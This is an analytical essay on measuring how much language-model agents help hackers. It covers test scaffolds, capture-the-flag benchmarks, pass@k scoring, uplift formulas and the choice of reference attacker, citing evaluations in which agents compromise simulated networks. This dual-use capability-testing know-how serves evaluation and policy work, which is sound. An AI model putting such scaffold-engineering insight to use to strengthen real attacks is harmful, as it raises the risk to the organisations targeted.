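# Choosing which attacker a test scaffold stands for when measuring AI's help to hackers

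## Scaffolds, uplift and the dispute over hidden help

AI companies, government institutes and university groups test how well language models can break into computer systems. A model on its own only produces text, so the testers run it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. The score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. But readers usually want to know how much a particular kind of attacker could do with the model, and that depends partly on whether the attacker would have a scaffold as good as the testers'. Testers disagree about how to account for this.

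Many of these tests use capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), security exercises borrowed from human competitions in which participants prove success by finding a hidden string, the flag. *InterCode* (2023), an early set of such tests for language models, took 100 challenges from picoCTF, a practice site at high-school level, and stored each as an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. Harder challenges put the flag on another machine. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes tasks in which the model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a machine on the network to fetch the flag. The tasks don't prescribe a method.

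### One task, turn by turn

Suppose an easy challenge consists of a folder and the sentence "The librarian scrambled her note; find the flag." The scaffold sends the model this sentence, with instructions for running a command and submitting an answer.

1. The model outputs a command that lists the folder's contents. It cannot run anything itself, so the scaffold picks the command out of the text, runs it in a sealed-off environment and adds the result to the conversation: one file, a note.
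2. The model outputs a command that prints the note. Back comes a line of gibberish with the spacing and punctuation of an ordinary sentence.
3. The model's next text identifies a letter-shift cipher, in which every letter stands for the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and includes a short program that prints all 25 possible shifts. The scaffold runs it. One line of the output is readable English and ends in a string with the format of a flag.
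4. The model submits that string, the scaffold compares it with the stored answer, and the run ends.

Tests of much harder tasks use the same loop. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model issues commands with no human involved until it retrieves the flag or reaches its limit of 1,000 commands. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent acts, a checker returns 1 for a correct flag and 0 otherwise, and the action and its result are added to memory. This repeats for at most *N* rounds. The outer loop clears the memory and restarts the task, up to *k* times.

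An agent can submit a correct flag without carrying out a successful attack. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* that it can also stumble on an exposed flag, recall it from training data, look it up or guess it. They reconstruct the whole run to find out how the agent got the flag.

### The parts people can engineer

Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) improved a scaffold for the *InterCode* challenges step by step in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, which makes the paper a useful guide to what can be adjusted in a scaffold.

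- Instructions: the text that tells the model how to work. They had the model write down a thought before each action, and later added a planning step.
- Tools: the programs and interfaces within the model's reach. They installed security programs and code libraries that the model had tried to use and found missing.
- Memory: how much of the run the model still sees. The original set-up kept the last five actions and cut each output to 500 characters; they kept the full history and allowed 3,500 characters per output.
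- Division into sub-agents: several model instances with different jobs. One system in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) has a supervisor that directs sub-agents.
- Retries: more rounds within a run, and more fresh runs.
- Checking of answers: software that tests a candidate result before it counts, for instance by running a program to see whether a supposed flaw really makes it crash.

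A scaffold's gains can come from routine engineering. The best scaffold that Turtayev and colleagues built solved 81 of 85 tasks. The count fell to 78 when they removed the extra software packages and to 77 with 10 rounds instead of 30. The largest loss, to 73, came from going back to the original, less reliable way of reading commands out of the model's text, a change that involves no hacking knowledge.

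Other parts contain a lot of it. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent that looks for software flaws into the model, a general-purpose scaffold and a "playbook" of knowledge about how to find flaws. In earlier work, humans supplied this knowledge. The playbook would fall under instructions in the list above, and the knowledge in it is general enough to be useful against many targets.

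Target-specific information is separate from the scaffold. It consists of facts about the system under attack, or about the solution, that the agent receives before it starts. Yan, in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, separates these hints from the tools and the grader, and gives as examples a crash record or a ready-made input that triggers the flaw. In the librarian task, a general decoding program is part of the scaffold, while a line in the instructions that reveals the cipher is target-specific information. The distinction is less clear when a tester installs a decoder for letter shifts because they know this task needs one.

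### Elicitation and uplift

Elicitation is work done after training to bring out what a model can do. It includes prompting, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also lists generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of a model criticise each other. The institute cites research in which the gains from elicitation were comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much training compute. It also notes that malicious actors vary widely in their ability to apply these techniques, their expertise in writing prompts and judging the output, and their access to computing power.

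Uplift is the difference between what a given attacker achieves with the model and what the same attacker achieves without it. Measuring it directly takes people and a comparison group. In a biology example from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts using frontier models as for a group with only the internet. In hacking, RAND, a US research organisation, ran a trial with human participants and found no statistically significant uplift. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial's participants generally struggled even with AI assistance. It also concludes that the systems of April 2026 make offensive skills much more widely available than those of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise.

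Most published numbers come from agent runs with no human attacker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls its autonomous CTF suite a meaningful proxy for uplift, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also runs agents on CTFs to quantify uplift. The obvious gap in this proxy is that nobody measures what the attacker would have managed without the agent. If a criminal team could already solve a task in an afternoon with its existing tools, an agent that solves it has shown capability, and perhaps saved some labour, but has not given the team a new ability.

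### One attempt or several

Scores also depend on how many tries count. Success in one attempt (written pass@1) is the chance that a single run finds the flag. Success in *k* attempts (pass@*k*) is the chance that at least one of *k* runs does. Wei and colleagues estimate it from a larger batch of runs. If an agent makes *n* runs at a task and *c* of them succeed, then

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

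where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible selections of *k* runs that contain only failures. The test's overall score is the average over all tasks.

If an agent succeeds in 3 of 12 runs at the librarian task, its pass@1 is 3/12, or 25%. Of the 220 ways to pick three of the twelve runs, 84 contain only failures, so the same agent's pass@3 is 1 − 84/220, or about 62%. In the tests by Turtayev and colleagues, GPT-4 in the basic scaffold solved 40 of 85 tasks with one attempt and 53 with ten.

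Which figure matters depends on the target. An attacker who studies a copy of a program on a private machine can start over as often as the budget allows. When a login page locks the account after a few failures, each attempt affects the next, so Wei and colleagues set *k* to 1 for such cases. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports the cost per success, reasoning that some attackers can try many systems, retry without consequence and need only an occasional success. Attackers differ most in the costs that Irregular says this figure leaves out: developing the agent, fitting it to a specific target and paying a human in the loop.

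### The dispute

Three broad types of attacker are enough to follow the argument, though formal scales distinguish more. A novice has little training and mostly uses ready-made tools. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues expect low-skill, opportunistic attackers of this kind, known as "script kiddies", to gain most from AI-assisted coding. A skilled criminal team can write and adapt its own software, and will pay for that work if it expects to earn the money back. A state team can assign specialists to a single target for a long time and doesn't need to make a profit.

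A tester has to decide which attacker, called the reference actor, a test represents. The dispute is about hidden help. Evaluators give hidden help when they supply human skill that the reference actor could not supply or obtain, and that skill is counted as the model's in the result.

One side says that an engineered scaffold adds hidden human expertise to the test. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline around a very small model and ran it on a program with nine planted weaknesses. The pipeline included hand-written patterns for spotting suspicious code, a hand-crafted collection of attack inputs and a checker that ran the program to confirm each crash. It found all nine. Without the hand-crafted parts, the same model found none that a crash confirmed, or two if citing the right line of code counted as a find. Reporting that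 the model found all nine would therefore have credited it with the researchers' work. The experiment shows how complete this misattribution can be, but it is little evidence of how common it is, because it covered one target and a model far weaker than the leading ones.

Larger models have shown a similar pattern. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built a toolkit called Incalmo, which turns a model's high-level instructions into specific commands. Models using it fully compromised 5 of 10 simulated networks and partly compromised 4 more. No model completed an attack on any of them without it, and the best result was a single stolen file. Anthropic says the researchers built some of the tooling with these scenarios in mind, which makes that tooling close to target-specific information.

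The other side argues that a test without a good scaffold underestimates what attackers will do. Turtayev and colleagues reached 95% on a set of challenges where Google DeepMind had reported 29%, though with newer models, a slightly different selection of tasks and five attempts at each. Their study also contains a cleaner comparison. GPT-4o solved 43 of 85 tasks in ten attempts with the basic scaffold, and 79 in five attempts with an improved scaffold in which it also did the planning. Anyone who saw only the first result would have badly underestimated the model, and the improvements were mostly well-known techniques.

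Harder tests support the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving a scaffold and raised a leading model's score on its hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Its best scaffold matched the unoptimised one's performance with about 13% of the tokens, the units of text that a model processes and a user pays for. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, GPT-5 outperformed half of the human professionals when it ran in a custom scaffold, meaning one that skilled people build or tune for hacking. The same model outperformed only two of them in Codex, a coding agent that anyone can install and use unchanged. Some of that gap may arise because the other scaffolds could not keep working for the ten hours that the humans and the custom scaffold had, but the ability to keep working is also something that engineers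 build. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a test's scaffold is just one configuration, and real adversaries might develop better ones.

Some improvements don't need a human expert. Wei and colleagues barred outside help and let an open model refine its own prompts after failed attempts. They excluded outside knowledge because it "muddies the water as to whether the model actually contributed to the risk", which is the first side's worry. Eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing under $36, still raised performance on a set of *InterCode* tasks by more than 40% relative to the baseline. People did design the starting scaffold and the refinement procedure, so they still contributed to the result.

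Both sides can be right about the same test because they have different attackers in mind. A state team could plausibly write a toolkit comparable to Incalmo, so for that team the runs without it are misleading. For a novice, the result on the nine networks overstates what the model provides, because a novice could not write such a toolkit and would need someone to publish one that works just as well on networks its makers have never seen. The right reading depends on whether the reference actor could do the engineering or obtain it.

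The EU's current code of practice for AI developers contains the same tension. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation that minimises underestimation of the model's capabilities and also matches the capabilities of potential misusers. These requirements are compatible for a state team but can conflict for a novice, because the scaffold that gets the most out of the model may be one that no novice has.

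The answer for a given scaffold can also change with a new model. Anthropic later repeated one of the Incalmo scenarios, a simulation of the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had needed the toolkit to make any progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 2 of 5 trials with only a command line and standard security software, so it could sometimes manage without the toolkit on that network. On 5 of the 9 networks in the later tests, it still made no meaningful progress without the toolkit.

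## When scaffold engineering counts as hidden help

When Anthropic ran the Equifax scenario without the Incalmo toolkit, it learned how far Claude Sonnet 4.5 can get largely by itself. The runs with Incalmo are evidence of what someone who has such a toolkit could do with a Claude model. A tester has to treat the toolkit differently for each of these questions.

### The model alone, and the attacker with the model

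When the question is about the model, the scaffold is a confound because it also affects the score, and testers can't tell from the score alone how much is due to the model. Suppose one model scores 30% in a scaffold that its testers tuned for a month, and another scores 20% in a plain one. The first model may be no better than the second. Testers can't remove the scaffold, because a model can't run commands without one. But they can keep it simple and use the same one for every model, which is roughly what "unaided" means in practice.

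A scaffold can also confound a score by pushing it down, so that a low result reflects the scaffold as much as the model. In an informal note from late 2024, *(Work in Progress) Building evaluations for cybersecurity assistance*, Lukošiūtė mentions cases where one group of researchers concluded that a model couldn't do something, and another group then built a scaffold that saturated the same benchmark.

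An estimate of what a criminal group could do with the model has to include the scaffold, because the group would bring its own tools. If a tester removes the scaffold to see the model more clearly, the result describes a group working without those tools.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar at Yale, lists scaffolding alongside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as a way to enhance a trained model. Developers do part of this work themselves and sell the result. Someone who subscribes to a commercial coding agent gets a lot of other people's engineering along with the model. That engineering isn't hidden help for the subscriber, because it comes with the subscription.

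### The availability test

A scaffold component should therefore count as hidden help if the reference actor lacks the money, skill or time to build, buy or download it. This rule can be hard to apply, but it replaces arguments about whether a scaffold is "fair" with a question about attackers that evidence can help answer.

Free security programs are available to nearly everyone. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, name two long-established examples: fuzzers, which bombard a program with odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free framework for testing whether systems can be broken into. Any competent programmer could build the more reliable way of reading commands that helped Turtayev and colleagues so much, and everyone else can use it once a downloadable agent includes it. The hand-written code patterns in the pipeline by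 Riegler and colleagues are hidden help in a test about novices, but probably not in one about a team with a good security researcher. Extra attempts take computing time but very little skill, so whether they count as hidden help depends on how much money the attacker has.

A novice could download every program in a custom scaffold and still have no idea how to make them work together. In that case the assembly is the hidden help, and checking the parts one by one would miss it. Engineering time also has to be judged by who the attacker is. Criminals expecting a large ransom could easily justify the two weeks the UK AI Security Institute spent on scaffold work, while a beginner would first have to learn the skills to do it.

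The same rule applies to information about the target, since attackers do study their targets. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who scouts a system in advance, copies its behaviour and trains an agent on the copy. If the reference actor could find out which software version a server runs, the tester may put that in the instructions. A hint that only the challenge's author could have written breaks the rule, whichever attacker the scaffold stands for.

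Expert help isn't hidden if the tester reports that the score reflects the model plus a month of expert work. But the score still doesn't show what a novice could achieve with the model, and the help is hidden once someone repeats the score without mentioning it.

The opposite mistake, leaving out something the reference actor does have, can distort a result just as badly.

### Uplift for one attacker at a time

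Write *a* for the reference actor and *S* for the share of tasks solved. The uplift for *a* is then

*U*(*a*) = *S*(*a*, with the model and *a*'s own tooling) − *S*(*a*, without the model).

The result with the model and the baseline without it both describe the same attacker. A team that gives up the model keeps its fuzzers and its experience, so these count in the baseline too. For a team able to write a pipeline like the one by Riegler and colleagues, the baseline would include the hand-written patterns and the crash checker, run without a language model. These tools might find some of the planted weaknesses by themselves.

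In an invented example, a test has 40 tasks. A model solves 10 of them in an off-the-shelf agent and 24 in a custom scaffold. Without the model, a novice solves none and a criminal team solves 16. Of the two, only the team could build the custom scaffold.

| Attacker | Scaffold in the test | Solved with the model | Solved without it | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Off-the-shelf agent | 10 | 0 | 25 points |
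| Novice | Custom scaffold | 24 | 0 | 60 points |
| Criminal team | Custom scaffold | 24 | 16 | 20 points |
| Criminal team | Off-the-shelf agent | 10 | 16 | None |

The novice's uplift is 25 percentage points, because the novice has only the off-the-shelf agent. A tester who assumes the novice has the custom scaffold gets 60. Even the 25-point figure is right only if the novice gets as much out of the agent as the testers did. The team's uplift is 20 points. If the tester runs only the off-the-shelf agent, the team's calculated uplift is minus 15 points, and since the team would not use that agent, the model appears to offer it no help.

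It is possible to work out the size of these errors without knowing anything about the attackers' unaided skill. The baseline is the same in the reported and the true uplift, so it cancels:

reported uplift − true uplift = *S*(model in the tester's scaffold) − *S*(model in *a*'s own scaffold).

In the example, the two scaffolds differ by 14 tasks out of 40, or 35 points. Using the wrong one raises the novice's figure by 35 points and lowers the team's by 35, from 20 to minus 15. Human trials are slow and expensive, but running the same model in two scaffolds is fairly cheap, so a tester who is unsure which scaffold the reference actor has can at least measure how much the choice changes the result.

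### If the team works alongside the agent

An important simplification in the example is that the team either runs the agent on all 40 tasks or does all 40 by hand. A real team would probably do both and keep whatever worked.

The uplift then depends on how many tasks the agent, the team or both can solve. The separate totals don't give that number, because they don't show how far the two sets of tasks overlap. If the 24 tasks that the agent solves in the custom scaffold include all 16 that the team can do, the combined total is 24 and the uplift stays at 20 points. If the two sets have no task in common, they cover all 40 tasks and the uplift is 60 points.

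By this reckoning, even the off-the-shelf agent might help the team. Together they would solve between 16 and 26 tasks, an uplift of zero to 25 points. A tester could narrow these ranges a great deal by publishing which tasks each side solved. The ranges also hold only if the team and the agent work separately. If someone on the team watches the agent and corrects it when it gets stuck, the two may solve tasks that neither could alone, and the total could exceed 26.

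Success rates miss other benefits, such as the lower cost and larger scale that Lukošiūtė and Swanda list among the reasons attackers adopt a new technology. Percentage points also don't measure harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect more damage when a technology appeals to a very capable attacker who intends to do a lot of harm, and also when it lets many less skilled people attempt attacks that used to require expertise. So the team's 20 points could easily matter more or less than the novice's 25, depending on what the tasks stand for and how many novices there are.

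### Without this model, or without any model

"Without the model" can mean that the attacker has no language model at all, or that they lack only the new one and can still use last year's. The table uses the first meaning, but the second is usually more relevant to deciding whether to release one more model.

Measuring the gain against an older model can change the numbers a lot. Suppose an older model solves 20 of the 40 tasks in the team's custom scaffold. The new model solves 24, so the team gains 10 percentage points, half the gain shown in the table. If the older model solves 8 tasks in the novice's off-the-shelf agent, the novice gains 5 points from the new model instead of 25.

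*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If a release only reproduces what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, the added risk is minimal. The framework notes that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models against such baselines. Unless evaluators also run the older model in the same scaffold, readers can't separate what the new model adds from what the scaffold already achieved.

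### Those who can build the scaffold need the model least

The attackers who can build a good custom scaffold are mostly those who can already hack. Skill therefore raises both terms of the formula: what the attacker achieves with the model and what the attacker achieves alone. In the invented example, the team completes 14 more tasks than the novice with the model, but its uplift is smaller because it completes 16 more without it.

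The 60-point figure is worse than an ordinary overestimate because it combines the team's scaffold with the novice's baseline. It describes an attacker who is skilled enough to build the custom scaffold but can't solve a single task by hand, and there may be very few such people.

Kapoor and colleagues analyze software that finds vulnerabilities automatically. They find that the risk that exists without open models depends heavily on the attacker's resources, and that sophisticated attackers often use automated tools already. A model gives such an attacker something new only if it improves on those tools.

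Lukošiūtė's note puts the point in terms of bottlenecks. Figures up to 2023 showed no clear increase in phishing emails, although language models could write them easily by 2022 and many people had expected a surge. Swanda, a security specialist who worked on the same project, explained that writing the email had never held attackers back. On this view, a tester should ask whether the model removes the step where a particular attacker gets stuck. Novices get stuck at almost every step, but a skilled team may get stuck at only one or two, and a small uplift at exactly those steps could let it finish an attack it would otherwise abandon.

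Skill at building scaffolds is only loosely linked to skill at hacking, however, because so much of the work is ordinary software engineering. An experienced programmer who has never broken into anything might solve 2 of the 40 tasks alone but build a scaffold in which the model solves 18. That is an uplift of 40 percentage points, more than either the novice or the criminal team gets. These numbers are invented too, but people like this are common enough that a tester shouldn't assume uplift falls steadily as skill rises, since it could peak somewhere in the middle.

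Wei and colleagues argue that agents that improve themselves without expert knowledge could still help less sophisticated attackers. Once a model can automate some of the scaffold engineering, that part no longer requires human skill, and anyone who can start the process and pay for it can get the result.

### Outside knowledge and causation

The availability test allows human expertise in a measurement of what a model contributes, provided that the attacker has that expertise. Wei and colleagues instead barred outside help so that it would not obscure the model's contribution. To support this choice, they cite work on marginal risk and on causation in tort law, the branch of law that deals with compensation for harm.

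Marginal risk is the additional risk that a technology creates compared with some baseline. Kapoor and colleagues developed the idea for open models. In their biology example, a language model can produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of the same information is on Wikipedia, so the model adds less risk than its output alone would suggest.

Their framework doesn't require excluding human skill, though. Its first step is to identify the threat, including the possible malicious actors and their resources, since an individual hacker and a state-sponsored group will use different methods. The next two steps set out the risk and the defences that exist without the model. The analyst then estimates what the model adds by subtracting this baseline, which includes the attacker's expertise, so that expertise doesn't count as the model's work.

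So marginal risk depends on the attacker, which supports calculating it separately for each one. Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They concluded in early 2024 that open models added little risk in vulnerability detection, and that analysis now needs redoing. Ramakrishnan notes that by April 2026 Anthropic was claiming that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. That is a developer's claim about its own model and doesn't show what attackers can do with an open one, but it suggests how quickly the first term of the subtraction can change.

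The legal argument also depends on a comparison. A common test in tort law is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Ramakrishnan applies this test to an attack on critical infrastructure, asking whether the model enabled someone to carry out a cyberattack that she would not otherwise have conducted. This is very close to asking whether the model gave uplift to one attacker for one attack.

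An event can have more than one but-for cause. Suppose the 24 tasks solved in the custom scaffold include all 16 that the criminal team can do alone. The team fails on the other 8 without the model. If the off-the-shelf agent can't solve those 8 either, the team also fails on them without the custom scaffold. Because both are necessary, there is no useful way to say what percentage of the success belongs to the model, but the team still would not have solved those 8 tasks without it.

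RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, whose findings the blog post *AI Liability* (2024) reproduces, explains that most American courts hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling a third party to cause harm if that was reasonably foreseeable. Some require the misuse to have been especially easy to foresee, and it is very uncertain how courts will apply the rule to AI. Still, if criminals could be expected to write a certain kind of scaffold, the legal reasoning seems to favour including it in the test. Wei and colleagues observe that liability standards may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications. They also mention SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill that would have covered models modified with no more than a set amount of computing, which also draws the line by what someone could do with limited resources.

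Testers should borrow the but-for question but not the courts' rules of evidence. According to Ramakrishnan, judges often relax the proof of causation they require when a strict standard would shut out a whole class of injured people with plausible claims. In cases about missing warnings, for instance, they may presume that the victim would have followed a proper warning. Courts relax the standard to be fair to both parties, but a tester who presumed that an attacker would have failed without the model would be making up the baseline.

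The choice by Wei and colleagues is still reasonable. They had no human baseline to subtract, and excluding outside help shows more clearly what the model can achieve with a given amount of computing. They also say that real attackers can do more, including adding tools and revising instructions by hand after looking at failed runs, and they leave a wider analysis to future work. Their results are best read as a measure of what the model can do by itself, which is closer to a lower bound on what an attacker with relevant expertise could do with it.

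### If someone publishes the scaffold

Once one skilled person puts a custom scaffold online, novices can download it. A tester who assumes that novices lack the scaffold could therefore be wrong within a week.

The availability test already allows for this, as long as the tester puts a date on the answer. In a test about novices, the scaffold is hidden help until it is published and a novice can make it work. From then on, even though the model hasn't changed, the 60 points in the example are the right figure, or an upper limit if the novice gets less out of the scaffold than its author did.

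It is well established that one expert's work can make other kinds of misuse easier for everyone else. Kapoor and colleagues describe this for sexualised images made without the subject's consent. Making them in Photoshop took some skill, but non-experts could do it much more easily once somebody had fine-tuned an open image model for the purpose and made it available. We would need evidence about attackers to know whether novices can take up published attack tools as easily.

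The objection is strongest when a decision can't be reversed. When a developer offers a model only through its own service, it can watch for misuse and withdraw access if a dangerous scaffold appears. Kapoor and colleagues point out that neither is generally possible with open weights, since existing copies stay in circulation. People will be able to combine an open model released today with every scaffold published over the following years. A test that uses only the scaffolds novices can download this month is therefore too narrow for deciding whether to release open weights.

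The tester can report an uplift of 25 points with the tools novices have now, and of up to 60 points if a scaffold as good as the custom one becomes public and easy to use. Presenting 60 points as today's uplift would be misleading. Reporting both figures lets people who disagree about the second one argue about how likely publication is and how soon it would happen, rather than whether the test was fair. Publication may also raise the novice's baseline, if the package contains tools that are useful without any model.

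### Worst-case tests

Some testers would rather not choose which attacker their scaffold stands for. They could use the best scaffold they can build, allow many attempts and report the highest score. If even that score is acceptable, the choice seems unnecessary.

Testers can choose some settings by raising them until the score stops improving. Wei and colleagues advise doing this for the number of attempts and the number of rounds per attempt, and showing that the score has levelled off. Each increase adds less to the score than the one before, so there is usually a point at which more computing hardly matters, and a tester can find it without making assumptions about attackers.

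Human expertise has no such natural stopping point. A specialist can keep adding hand-written rules and tools for more types of target until the specialist has solved the task and the model adds nothing. Every tester stops before that, because of a deadline, a budget or a sense that more help would be cheating. The scaffold then stands for an attacker with the same limits, usually one much like the evaluation team, with several AI engineers, a few weeks and a generous computing budget. Even the deliberately broad threat model of Wei and colleagues has a fixed computing budget.

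If capable engineers try hard in a worst-case test and the agent still solves none of the 40 tasks, a novice with an off-the-shelf version of the same model is unlikely to do better. But this result applies only to attackers who are no better at building scaffolds than the testers, and according to Lukošiūtė's note, researchers have underestimated models this way before. The test also measures only what the agent does by itself, so a low score can't rule out that the model helps a person working through an attack by hand.

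A high worst-case score is harder to use, because calculating uplift means subtracting what the attacker could do without the model, and nobody has specified the attacker. If the score is 24 out of 40, or 60%, the uplift is 60 percentage points over the novice's baseline of 0% but 20 over the team's baseline of 40%.

The largest score and the largest uplift may also belong to different attackers. In the table, the team has the higher score, 24 tasks, but the novice has the higher uplift, 25 points, with a score of only 10 tasks. A tester looking for the worst-case uplift therefore has to calculate uplift for each plausible attacker, using that attacker's own tools and baseline, and take the maximum.

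## Choosing the attacker a test should represent

Most evaluation teams don't have time to calculate uplift for every plausible attacker. They can shorten the list by keeping only the attackers for whom a different result could change the decision that the test will inform.

Suppose a developer is considering an identity check for anyone who wants its model to help with hacking tasks. The check would put off many novices, but a criminal team could probably get past it with a stolen passport. The developer would then want to measure the novices' uplift, because it shows how much the check could prevent. A hospital group has more reason to ask about criminal teams if it is deciding what to spend on protection against ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. Someone who is about to publish a model's weights can exclude hardly anyone from using it.

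Testers can't list every attacker. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency, suggests grouping attackers by motive and sophistication, as network defenders already do. The usual starting groups are state-linked hackers and criminals who want money. Testers can split each of these again, for example into groups that build their own tools and groups that rely on off-the-shelf ones, which is nearly the distinction a scaffold test needs. The draft also mentions sellers of break-in methods, politically motivated "hacktivists" and individuals who simply want to cause harm.

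For each group, NIST recommends writing a "threat profile" before training the model. The profile records who the actor is, what malicious task they intend, how the model would help and how this would lead to harm. Two actors can want the same capability for different reasons. For example, a criminal organisation and a state might both want to automate the search for software flaws, but use the flaws they find quite differently.

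### Describing the attacker

A label such as "criminal team" is too vague to build a test from, since one tester will imagine two teenagers and another a company with paid staff. A usable description covers skill, headcount, money, time, computing power, access to the model and knowledge of the target. The table gives these details for two invented attackers and, in the last column, for the "non-state external threats" that *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines for companies that sign the EU's code.

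| | Novice (invented) | Criminal team (invented) | Non-state external threat (Samwald and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Can install software and follow a guide | Good programmers, one with hacking experience | Experienced cybersecurity professionals |
| Headcount | 1 | 4 | About 10 |
| Money | $200 | $50,000 | Up to EUR 1 million |
| Time | Two weekends | Six weeks | Several months |
| Computing power | A laptop | Rented servers | Not specified |
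| Model access | A public service with its safeguards on | A public service and a downloaded open model | Not specified |
| Knowledge of the target | Whatever a web search turns up | Software versions, learned by scouting | No existing access to the organisation |

The two gaps in the last column matter for a test of AI agents because two attackers with equal skill and the same scaffold can get different results if only their access to the model differs. An attacker who uses a developer's own service has to deal with refusals and monitoring. One who has downloaded or stolen the weights doesn't, and can also train the model further. NIST advises evaluators who test safeguards to consider every level of access, from a limited connection to the developer's service up to possession of the code and parameters.

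The money row should show how much the attacker would spend on the job, which may be much less than the attacker has. A team with $50,000 won't spend all of it on attacking a victim who can pay $10,000. But the team might spend it all on a scaffold that works against a hundred such victims, so the tester has to decide whether to count the engineering costs against one attack or many. NIST similarly suggests that evaluators can control a test's running costs to approximate what the attacker would be willing to pay.

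Once the description is written down, the tester can check whether this attacker could build, buy or download each part of the scaffold.

### Two ready-made descriptions

Testers can take some of their attackers from the five-level scale of "operational capacity" that Nevo and colleagues at RAND published in 2024. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the scale as running from OC1, amateur attempts, to OC5, top-priority operations by institutions with strong cyber capabilities. The paper uses the levels in between for some of its scenarios, with a ransomware attack at OC3 and the disruption of infrastructure at OC4.

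The scale is more useful than a ranking of organisations because it classifies operations. A state agency with thousands of staff may assign only a few of them to a minor target for a week, so a tester who has a state in mind still has to judge how much effort the target would justify. The tester also has to turn the level into a scaffold, because "OC3" alone doesn't specify whether the attackers write their own agent or install one.

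The EU definition is more concrete. Samwald and colleagues describe operations roughly comparable to those of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the specific operation. The group already has major infrastructure for attacks but no existing access to the target organisation. If "several months" means four, the group has 40 person-months, and two members working on a scaffold for two weeks would use about one person-month. The group could clearly build a custom scaffold within these limits, and may well have one already from earlier operations.

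But Samwald and colleagues wrote the definition for securing models rather than testing them, as part of a measure under which a company states which attackers its security should keep away from its models. The RAND scale also comes from work on securing models, a report called *Securing AI Model Weights*. The people who could steal a model only partly overlap with the people who could misuse one. A novice with an ordinary subscription, for example, might do damage without breaking into the developer's servers. The definition also assumes a single target, the AI company, whereas a criminal who misuses a model might attack hundreds of small, poorly defended firms.

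A tester can still use the definition to describe a strong criminal group. But it would be a mistake to cite it as the EU's position on which attacker a hacking test should represent, because the code's glossary has no corresponding definition of a misuse actor.

### What official texts ask for

Samwald and colleagues require signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation in tests. At a minimum, the elicitation must match both the misuse actors in the company's risk scenarios and the expected context of use, for instance with equivalent scaffolding or tools. That context includes products into which the company plans to build the model, and known products built on similar models if the company can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

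Because these are minimums, a company that tests a novice scenario in an expert's scaffold meets them. The code therefore creates less conflict between getting the most out of a model and matching a novice than it might seem to. But the code also requires external validity, meaning that results should be a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A score for a novice scenario would be hard to defend as such a guide if it came from an expert's scaffold.

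The company writes its own risk scenarios, so it largely decides which misuse actors are relevant. For hacking, the code narrows this choice somewhat by defining the risk of "cyber offence" to include both significantly lower barriers to entry for malicious actors and a significantly greater impact from attacks. Lower barriers mainly concern novices, while greater impact depends more on what skilled groups could do. A company that tested for only one of these would struggle to claim it had covered the risk.

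NIST tells evaluators to maximise the model's performance and, when they interpret the result, to account for any difference between their own effort or resources and what an attacker could apply. The wording isn't limited to attackers who are better equipped than the evaluators, so a team that spent more than the novice its test represents should adjust the figure too. The draft's appendix on cyberattacks is closer to the idea of a reference actor. It says the purpose of elicitation is to measure the model using methods about as effective as the attackers' own.

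The appendix also warns that outsiders will keep improving scaffolds after a release. It suggests that developers include an estimate of these future gains in their assessment, but acknowledges that the field still needs better methods for making such estimates.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had an unusually direct clause on attackers, which the policy no longer contains. To show that a model was unlikely to reach certain danger thresholds, the company had to demonstrate, among other things, that researchers with enough resources to extrapolate to "realistic attackers" could not get sufficiently useful results from it. The company would also consider the gains from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that such attackers could use.

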